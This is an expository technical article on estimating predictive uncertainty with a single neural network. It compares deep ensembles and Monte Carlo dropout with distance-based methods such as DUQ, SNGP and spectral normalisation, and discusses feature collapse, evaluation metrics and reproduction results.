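# Single-Model Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks: Alternatives to Deep Ensembles and Monte Carlo Dropout

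## Predictive uncertainty, and what ensembles and dropout cost

Predictive uncertainty estimation measures how far to trust each prediction a machine learning model makes. A neural network that reads medical scans or steers a car will eventually meet inputs it handles badly, and an uncertainty score that rises on those inputs lets a person or a backup system step in. The usual method, a deep ensemble, trains several networks and measures how much their predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts of it switched off. Both multiply the computation needed for each prediction, so since about 2018 researchers have proposed methods that try to get a comparable score from one network, trained once, usually in a single pass. These are called single-model or deterministic methods.

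### What one network outputs

A classification network ends in a layer that produces one real number per class, the logit $f_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Practitioners commonly read the largest of the probabilities as the network's confidence.

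A regression network usually outputs one number and learns by squared error, which leaves no room for uncertainty. A mean-variance network outputs two, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and treats the target as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with those parameters. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train it on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

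$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the loss through the logarithm term. If the typical error around some input is 2, the loss is lowest at a variance of 4, so the network learns to predict the size of the noise. A known flaw of this objective is that it divides each point's error by the predicted variance, so points that the network fits badly and assigns a large variance have little influence on the predicted mean. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point to reweighted versions of the loss that correct for this in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

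Both kinds of output describe the spread of labels around inputs like those in the training set. Neither loss constrains the outputs elsewhere, and softmax outputs there tend to be overconfident. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with a function fitted between two groups of points. The function keeps rising beyond them, and the softmax turns the extrapolated value into a probability of 1.

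*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for the large class of networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant inside each. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor. A gap of 1 between two classes gives a softmax probability of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. In the limit, the probability of one class goes to 1, provided that no two classes have exactly the same linear part in that region. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, only moves the point at which this happens further out.

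The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The same paper has a contrasting result for radial basis function networks. Their logits are sums of terms that decay with distance from the training points, so their probabilities become nearly uniform far from the data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. For example, the outcome of a fair coin toss is uncertain however many tosses one has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The terms are older than machine learning, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two notions of probability, the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019),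 in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the distinction matters more as machine learning moves into applications with safety requirements.

The boundary between noise and learnable variation depends on the model. If a hospital's records omit patients' ages, the variation due to age looks like noise, but some of it becomes learnable once age is included. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention. It is still useful in practice because more labelled examples help with unfamiliar inputs but not with ambiguous ones.

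To put numbers on the two parts, one needs several predictions for the same input. Suppose that $M$ networks output class distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$. Write $H$ for entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is zero bits when one class has all the probability and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + I$$

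The left side represents total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, represents the epistemic part. It equals the average divergence of the members from their mean, so it is zero when they all agree.

If two ensemble members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both members instead output (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total uncertainty are the same, but the whole bit is aleatoric.

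For regression, the matching identity is that the total variance equals the mean of the members' variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of their means (epistemic). Two members with means of 10 and 14 and a variance of 1 each give a total variance of 5, of which 4 is epistemic.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived both decompositions for a type of Bayesian network. To show why separating the terms is useful, they sampled 750 inputs from three clusters, with sparse regions in between, and made the noise vary with the input. The epistemic term was high where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty did not pick out those regions because it also depends on the noise.

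Mutual information is nonetheless a debatable measure of ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a learner for whom every probability of the positive class between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is the conventional way to represent complete ignorance. Its mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, whereas a learner that has narrowed the options to certainly positive or certainly negative gets the full bit. The measure is therefore high when confident predictions contradict each other, and it will miss ignorance that appears as a spread of vague predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges such drawbacks but uses mutual information because it is widely used and has worked well in practice. Another concern is empirical. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking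 Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that the aleatoric and epistemic terms rank real images in nearly the same order.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble gets its several predictions by training several networks. In the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each of the $M$ networks (5 by default) has a probabilistic output, either softmax or a mean and variance. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the whole dataset, shuffled in its own order. At test time, every network processes the input. For classification, the ensemble averages the probabilities; for regression, it takes the mean and variance of the mixture, as in the example above. An optional step adds slightly perturbed copies of the training examples, which helped on some datasets and made little difference on others once the ensemble had several members.

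Training each member on a different random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the random initializations already provide enough variety.

Training computation, stored weights and computation per prediction all scale with $M$. Training the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The benefit of adding members shrinks quickly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789, so five members gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from ten.

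### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, which reduces overfitting. It is normally switched off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They pass the same input through the network $T$ times, drawing a new random selection each time, and average the outputs to get the prediction. For regression, the uncertainty is the variance of the $T$ outputs plus a noise term, which they compute from the training settings and which is the same for every input. For classification, the $T$ outputs can replace those of the $M$ ensemble members in the entropy decomposition.

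They justify this by arguing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions, so each random selection acts as a sample from the plausible settings of the weights. In one demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step and made 100 passes at each angle. At intermediate angles the network classified the image as a 5, but the softmax value for that class varied between passes across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which would not have been visible from a single pass.

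Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run and one set of weights, and it works on any network already trained with dropout. Prediction takes $T$ forward passes per input. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and found 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. On hardware with spare capacity, the passes can run in parallel without adding delay, but the total computation still grows with $T$.

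### Why ensembles became the standard to beat

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two methods by training on images of handwritten digits and testing on images of letters, where any confident answer is wrong. Dropout still gave confident answers for some letters, while the ensemble's entropy rose much faster as members were added. On ten regression datasets, the ensemble matched or beat dropout on likelihood. On the dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 1.38 against dropout's 1.99, but its average error was larger, at 2.09 against 1.66. They attribute the larger error to a training loss that does not optimize squared error alone.

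*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) convinced many researchers that ensembles work best under dataset shift, when the test data differ from the training data. The study applied 16 types of image corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On clean or lightly corrupted images, most methods had similarly low calibration error. As the corruption grew, ensembles kept the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error, while temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, deteriorated badly. Enlarging a single network by doubling its number of filters brought no improvement at medium and strong corruption. On handwritten digits, however, a variational Bayesian network held up better than ensembles under shift. One author, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had also invented deep ensembles, but Gillis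 and Trappenberg cite a separate benchmark, by Gustafsson and colleagues, in which ensembles also did well.

Ensembles are commonly thought to outperform dropout because their members differ more. Following Fort and colleagues, Gillis and Trappenberg describe networks trained from different random starts as settling into distinct solutions, separated by regions of high loss, that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. The thinned networks that dropout produces all stay close to one solution and tend to err together. The survey also cautions that the ensemble's advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated, and that much of it comes from using $M$ times the training computation, so a fair comparison requires equal computation.

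### What "single model" can mean

Methods that need less computation or memory than ensembles and dropout save on different resources. "Single model" can mean one training run, one stored set of weights or one forward pass per input, and a method may meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights stored | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
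| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | $T$ |
| Snapshot ensemble (copies saved during one run) | 1 | $M$ | $M$ |
| Ensemble distilled into one network | $M$, plus the distillation | 1 | 1 |

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. It needs little compute to run, but more compute to train than the ensemble itself. Some single-pass methods have smaller extra requirements that the table would not show, such as a second sweep through the training data or a set of held-out examples.

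A method that meets all three conditions cannot get a useful epistemic score from the decomposition above. With one member, the average entropy equals the total entropy, so the mutual information is zero for every input. The epistemic score has to come from another quantity, such as the distance between the input and the training data, measured on the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. This distance works only as long as the network avoids feature collapse, the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones.

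### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

Researchers cannot observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they judge estimates of it by their usefulness. They commonly use four measures, each of which tests something different.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer, averaged over a test set. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives an NLL of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It also applies to regression, where it can fall below zero because a probability density can exceed 1. NLL depends on both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, and Ovadia and colleagues note that it can put too much weight on very small probabilities.

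Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by bin size. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.60 and 26 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.08. The value depends on the choice of bins. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has an ECE of about zero, so a low ECE alone does not show that a model's predictions are informative.

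In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input, one from a different source than the training data, gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated model can reach 1. The value also varies with the choice of OOD data, because far-OOD inputs, such as photographs of textures for a network trained on objects, are generally easier to detect than near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes.

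The accuracy-rejection curve shows how well an uncertainty score identifies the model's mistakes on ordinary test inputs. To plot it, one discards the most uncertain 10% of predictions, then 20% and so on, and measures the accuracy on the rest. The area under the curve summarises the result, but it depends on the network's overall accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks predictions, because a more accurate network starts higher. Good results on this measure may not carry over to OOD detection. In *probly*, an ImageNet benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), an ordinary single network was highly competitive on the accuracy-rejection curve but clearly behind a deep ensemble at detecting far-OOD images.

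## Distance to class centroids: feature collapse and DUQ

Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, because shifting a photograph a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but not the content. Distance-based methods therefore compare feature vectors, the outputs of the last hidden layer, but ordinary training can map unfamiliar inputs to features similar to those of familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named this failure feature collapse and proposed deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) to avoid it.

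### Why training discards useful information

The DUQ paper gives an example in which each input has two features and the label depends only on the first. A network can ignore the second feature and still reach the best possible accuracy. Suppose the second feature was always close to zero in training but equals 1,000 in a test input. That input is clearly unlike the training data, but a network that ignores the second feature maps it to the same feature vector as a familiar input with the same first feature, so no distance computed from feature vectors can tell the two apart. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the second feature would still carry no information about the label.

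In a follow-up, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues illustrated feature collapse in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point well away from both clusters landed on top of one class.

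*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. It separates the features that determine an image's class from those that only identify its domain (for example, as an X-ray), and assumes that all training images come from one domain. If training keeps only the information needed for the label, the learned representation contains no information about the domain. Real networks compress their inputs only partly, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

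Their measurements suggest that the loss is nonetheless large in practice. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, then measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. A pretrained network that they left unchanged accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, but 79.7% of images showing new classes within the same domain. After they fine-tuned a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the narrow dataset, it accepted 38.9% and 61.8%, respectively. The fine-tuned model was better at detecting new classes but far worse at detecting images unrelated to its task.

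Accuracy and sensitivity to the input are therefore in tension. A good classifier has to treat thousands of dog photographs alike, which means discarding most of what distinguishes them, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs some of that information. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a loss term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. Accuracy improved, but the average AUROC over three OOD datasets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray used some OOD images to calibrate the detector, which probably raised both values, but the comparison is fair because both versions had that advantage.

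### A kernel in place of the softmax

DUQ removes the softmax layer and gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$, a vector that represents a typical member of the class. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector of input $x$. DUQ multiplies it by a weight matrix $W_c$ that belongs to the class and compares the result with the centroid:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

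This radial basis function kernel equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and decays towards 0 as they move apart. Here $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid, so the numerator is the mean squared difference between the vectors' entries. The user chooses the length scale $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the kernel decays.

The experiments below use $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes the denominator 0.02. A typical gap of 0.1 per entry, or one length scale, gives a mean squared distance of 0.01 and a kernel value of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. A gap of two length scales gives a mean squared distance of 0.04 and a kernel value of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. At three length scales, the kernel value is about 0.01.

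DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its confidence. Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values do not have to add up to one, so an input far from every centroid gets a value near zero for all of them.

The separate matrices let each class weigh the features in its own way, but they take up memory. In van Amersfoort's code for *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)* (2020), the default CIFAR-10 centroid is the same size as the feature vector, which has 512 entries for ResNet-18. The ten 512 by 512 matrices contain about 2.6 million weights. The same design with 1,000 classes would need about 262 million.

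### Training the network and moving the centroids

The training loss treats each class as its own yes-or-no question, an arrangement known as one-versus-rest. With $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one input is

$$L = -\sum_c \left[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\,\right]$$

Because the kernel is an exponential, $-\log K_c$ is the mean squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, which is 50 times the mean squared distance when $\sigma = 0.1$. The first term therefore pulls an input towards its own centroid. The second term pushes the input away from other centroids and matters only when the input is close to them. An input at a mean squared distance of 0.01 from its own centroid and 0.04 from one other has a loss of 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. Swapping the two distances raises the loss to 2.00 + 0.93 = 2.93.

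Gradient descent on this loss adjusts the network and the matrices $W_c$ while the centroids stay fixed. After each minibatch, DUQ moves the centroids by an exponential moving average. For each class it keeps a running count $N_c$ and a running sum $m_c$, and updates them with the $n_c$ examples of that class in the minibatch:

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\, n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

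The released code uses $\gamma = 0.999$ and minibatches of 128 images. Each minibatch contributes a thousandth of its count and sum to the running totals, so a centroid mostly reflects the last thousand or so minibatches, about two and a half passes through CIFAR-10. Gao and Zeng (2021) note in *Machine Learning (CS282) Final Project*, a student critique and reproduction of DUQ, that the slow average keeps training stable but makes convergence harder, which is why DUQ also penalises large network weights.

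This procedure does not prevent feature collapse. The loss pulls training inputs towards a few centroids, and the network can map an unfamiliar input close to one of them too.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

DUQ counters collapse with an extra term in the loss, weighted by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the sum of the kernel values changes as the input changes. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and positive when it is shorter or longer, so it discourages the sum from being either too insensitive or too sensitive to small changes in the input.

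The gradient penalty came from work on generative adversarial networks. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) compared the two-sided penalty with a one-sided version that punishes only gradients longer than 1. The two-sided version won 100 trials and lost 77, which was not a statistically significant difference, and they thought the one-sided version would probably do better in some settings. In principle, DUQ needs the two-sided version, because a one-sided penalty does not punish a gradient of zero.

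The released code subtracts 1 from the length of the gradient, whereas the formula in the paper subtracts 1 from the squared length. Both penalties are zero at a length of 1 and $\lambda$ at a length of 0. At a length of 2, however, the paper's penalty is $9\lambda$ and the code's is $\lambda$, so the code penalizes steep gradients much less.

The goal behind the penalty is a bi-Lipschitz feature extractor, one that neither shrinks nor stretches distances beyond fixed factors. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the condition as

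$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F(f(x_1),f(x_2)) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

where $d_I$ measures distance between inputs and $d_F$ distance between feature vectors. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because two distant inputs must have distant features. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, which helps the network generalise.

The gradient penalty is much weaker than this condition. It constrains the length of a single gradient, and only at the training inputs, whereas the lower bound must hold for every pair of inputs and so in every direction. In the two-feature example, the sum of the kernels could change at a rate of 1 with the first feature and not at all with the second. The penalty would then be zero, and an input with a second feature of 1,000 would still look ordinary. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the penalty prevents collapse, so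 the evidence for it is experimental.

### Two moons

The first experiment uses the two-moons dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class. With only two input dimensions, one can plot the uncertainty at every location. An ordinary softmax network has low uncertainty nearly everywhere except in a band along the class boundary. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a standard output layer computes confidence from an input's distance to the decision boundary, not its distance to the training data.

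In the DUQ paper, a deep ensemble had the same weakness on this dataset, while DUQ had high confidence on the crescents and low confidence elsewhere. The ensemble's uncertainty depends on disagreement among its members, which extrapolate in much the same way on a problem this simple.

A distance-based output layer does not by itself guarantee that a network will be uncertain far from its training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) attached one to a plain feed-forward network, with nothing to preserve distances in the earlier layers, and the model made confident predictions far from the crescents it was trained on.

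### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main tests measure how well the score separates ordinary test images from images from another dataset. In the first, the network learns to classify FashionMNIST's small grey pictures of clothing, and the OOD images are MNIST's handwritten digits, which have the same format. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, and an ensemble of five networks reached 0.861. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ reached 0.948. This difference of 0.007 is no larger than the spread the paper reports for DUQ's result, so the penalty contributes little to DUQ's advantage over the ensemble on this pair, which must come mostly from the kernel output.

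In the second test, the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD data came from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. DUQ reached 0.927, against 0.933 for the ensemble and 0.906 for a plain softmax network. Without the penalty, DUQ fell to 0.861. On photographs, then, replacing the softmax with distances to centroids made detection worse, and the penalty more than made up for it. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, as one would expect if the network has to keep information it does not need to predict the labels.

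These results support the claim that one network can match an ensemble at detecting far-OOD images. Neither pair tests near-OOD images.

### The saving comes at test time

One training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds for DUQ and 105 seconds for all five ensemble members together. A single member needs about 21 seconds, so DUQ takes almost five times as long per epoch as an ordinary network.

The gradient penalty causes most of this. Each training step computes the gradient of the kernel values with respect to the input, then differentiates that gradient with respect to the network's weights. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that this second differentiation takes extra memory as well as time. The penalty is not used after training, when DUQ needs one pass per input and the ensemble needs five.

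Other measurements of the training cost are somewhat lower. The repository *ML-Reproducibility-2020-DUQ*, by the GitHub group dsgiitr, reports CIFAR-10 training times of 210 seconds for DUQ and 60 seconds for each ensemble member. Testing took 4 seconds for DUQ and 14 for the ensemble. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) likewise put DUQ's runtime at 3.5 times that of a softmax network. DUQ's faster testing would benefit a team that trains a model once and runs it on millions of inputs, but it would save hardly anything for a team that retrains often and predicts little.

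### Reproductions and training failures

Gao and Zeng ran the official code with the published settings, and dsgiitr adapted that code. Both came close to the original figures. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, Gao and Zeng measured an AUROC of 0.940 for DUQ, and dsgiitr measured 0.947 for DUQ and 0.889 for an ensemble. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and includes the 2021 retest, which used a larger network.

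| Source | DUQ | Plain softmax | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ paper (2020) | 0.927 | 0.906 | 0.933 |
| Gao and Zeng | 0.916 | not tested | not tested |
| dsgiitr | 0.931 | not tested | 0.949 |
| Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.967 |

DUQ's score is stable across these studies, but the competing methods score higher in the later ones. DUQ led the softmax network by 0.021 in 2020 and by 0.008 in the retest, where the ensemble was clearly ahead. Mukhoti and colleagues, including van Amersfoort, found DUQ slightly behind softmax, at 0.937 against 0.944. Part of DUQ's original advantage therefore came from a weak baseline.

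Gao and Zeng also confirmed that the penalty matters on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC fell to 0.876 without it. Their two-moons plot was less convincing than the published one because it had a region of low uncertainty to the right of the data, which they attribute to the instability of the gradient penalty. They also raise an objection about residual blocks, which compute $x + g(x)$ and are the building blocks of most image networks. Forcing the gradient of such a block towards 1 can push $g$ towards zero, so that the block merely copies its input. DUQ penalises the gradient of the whole network, not of each block, so this need not happen, and the published CIFAR-10 results come from a residual network.

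DUQ had more serious problems on larger datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues left it out of their experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because training with its one-versus-rest loss did not converge. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, had the same convergence problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. They suspected the gradient penalty was the cause and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

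Even then, they had to balance the length scale, the moving-average constant and the learning rate, and at first they could train DUQ only on top of a pretrained feature extractor. Results also varied widely between runs. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, DUQ's AUROC was 0.887 with a spread of 0.063, while the ensemble's was 0.829 with a spread of 0.009. Removing the penalty did not make training easy, so the penalty is probably not the only cause of the difficulty. The loss may also contribute, because with 100 classes each image supplies one term that pulls it towards its class centroid and 99 that push it away from the others.

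### One score for two kinds of uncertainty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also acknowledge that DUQ does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An ambiguous image, such as a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog, has features between two centroids. If it lies at a mean squared distance of 0.04 from both, its confidence is 0.14. An image of something the network has never seen may lie at the same distance from one centroid and far from the rest, which also gives a confidence of 0.14. Hofman and colleagues, whose 2026 software library still includes DUQ, therefore treat its score as a measure of total uncertainty.

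The mixture is a disadvantage in active learning, where a model selects the examples that people should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool of handwritten digits with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one, and started from 20 labelled examples. Selecting examples with DUQ worked significantly worse than selecting them by the mutual information of an ensemble.

Gao and Zeng tried to fix the score by averaging the kernel values of the $k$ nearest centroids, reasoning that an ambiguous image is near two centroids and an unfamiliar one is near none. With $k = 2$, the AUROC on FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it fell from 0.916 to 0.864 with $k = 2$ and to 0.644 with $k = 4$. They suggest that the centroids are further apart for CIFAR-10, so the second-nearest one provides little useful information.

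DUQ also has no version for regression. Its loss measures how well the model predicts whether an input belongs to each of a fixed set of classes, and van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) see no way to extend this loss to a continuous target.

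## Bayesian output layers on distance-preserving features: SNGP and DUE

Two later methods replace DUQ's centroids with a Gaussian process output layer, which gives a mean and a variance at every input and can also handle regression. With a suitable kernel (the function that measures how similar two inputs are), the variance grows with distance from the training points. Liu and colleagues proposed the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which approximates the Gaussian process differently. Both methods constrain the layers below the output to prevent feature collapse.

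### The best forecast outside the training domain

Liu and colleagues motivate SNGP with a decision problem. A classifier with $K$ classes is trained on inputs from one domain, such as questions about the weather, but users may later give it any input. The training data cannot show how labels behave outside that domain, so they look for the forecast with the best worst-case performance over all possible labels outside it.

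The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome added up over the classes, shows why the answer is a uniform forecast. If the true class is $k$, the score is

$$1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2$$

and lower is better. An adversary picks the class with the smallest $p_k$, which is at most $1/K$. The sum of squares is at least $1/K$. Both terms reach these limits only when every class has probability $1/K$, so every other forecast has a worse worst case. With ten classes, the uniform forecast always scores 0.9. A forecast of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others scores 1.81 if the truth is one of those nine. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a family of scores that includes the log loss.

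For an input that may or may not lie inside the domain, the best forecast is a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x, \text{inside})\; p^*(\text{inside}) + \frac{1}{K}\; p^*(\text{outside})$$

If the network gives a class a probability of 0.95 and the input has a 60% chance of lying inside the training domain, the mixture gives that class a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. The 0.1 is the class's probability under a uniform distribution over ten classes, which the mixture uses for inputs outside the domain.

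The argument is deliberately pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues acknowledge in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the journal version of the SNGP paper, that the argument treats nature as an adversary and all classes as unrelated. But when a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class, is given a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, "truck" is a more sensible answer than a uniform guess.

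### From domain membership to distance

The theorem shows that a good forecast depends on the probability that an input lies inside the domain. It takes that probability as given and does not mention distance. Liu and colleagues add the distance themselves, reasoning that a model can judge membership only if it has a good notion of how far an input is from the training data. They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, $u(x)$, satisfies

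$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{in}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{in}}) = E_{x'}\lVert x - x'\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $x'$ ranges over the training domain.

They call this property a necessary condition for high-quality uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Distance is a plausible way to estimate membership, but a density model or a classifier trained to recognise foreign inputs could also do it.

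The formal definition is also flawed because it averages distance over all the training data. Suppose half the training points lie at −5 on a line and half at +5. The average squared distance is 25 at the empty midpoint and 50 at either cluster, so the definition treats the midpoint as closer to the training data than either cluster. The 2022 version drops the square, which makes the average distance 5 at all three points. A Gaussian process has high variance at the midpoint and low variance at the clusters, so it fails both definitions, although Liu and colleagues present it as the model that satisfies them. Distance to the nearest training points would fit their intention better.

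The definition requires a metric suited to the data, such as similarity of meaning between sentences, but the constraint on the network applies to plain distances between input vectors. In 2022, Liu and colleagues showed that a guarantee for the plain distance still implies one for the meaningful distance, with looser constants. For example, adding "not" to a sentence changes its surface little but its meaning a great deal. If the meaningful distance between the two versions is 50 times the surface distance, the lower bound for that pair is 50 times weaker. The constants therefore vary from pair to pair, and the result does not show that features follow meaning.

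### Spectral normalisation in residual networks

The output layer can measure distances usefully only if the layers below roughly preserve them, as the bi-Lipschitz condition requires. SNGP aims for this with spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this value, $\hat\lambda$, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound $c$, SNGP multiplies the matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$.

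On its own, a limit on stretching does nothing to prevent shrinking. The lower bound comes from the skip connection in a residual block, which computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ can stretch distances by a factor of at most $\alpha < 1$, the difference between two outputs is the difference between the inputs plus a change that is at most $\alpha$ times as large. That change cannot cancel the original difference. Each block therefore multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, and a network with $L-1$ blocks satisfies

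$$(1-\alpha)^{L-1}\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{L-1}\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.9$, the lower factor is $0.1^{12} = 10^{-12}$ and the upper factor is $1.9^{12} \approx 2{,}200$. Two inputs at a distance of 1 could have features a trillionth apart, a gap usually lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the factors are 0.28 and 3.1, which are much more useful bounds, but each block can barely change its input, so the network has little capacity to learn.

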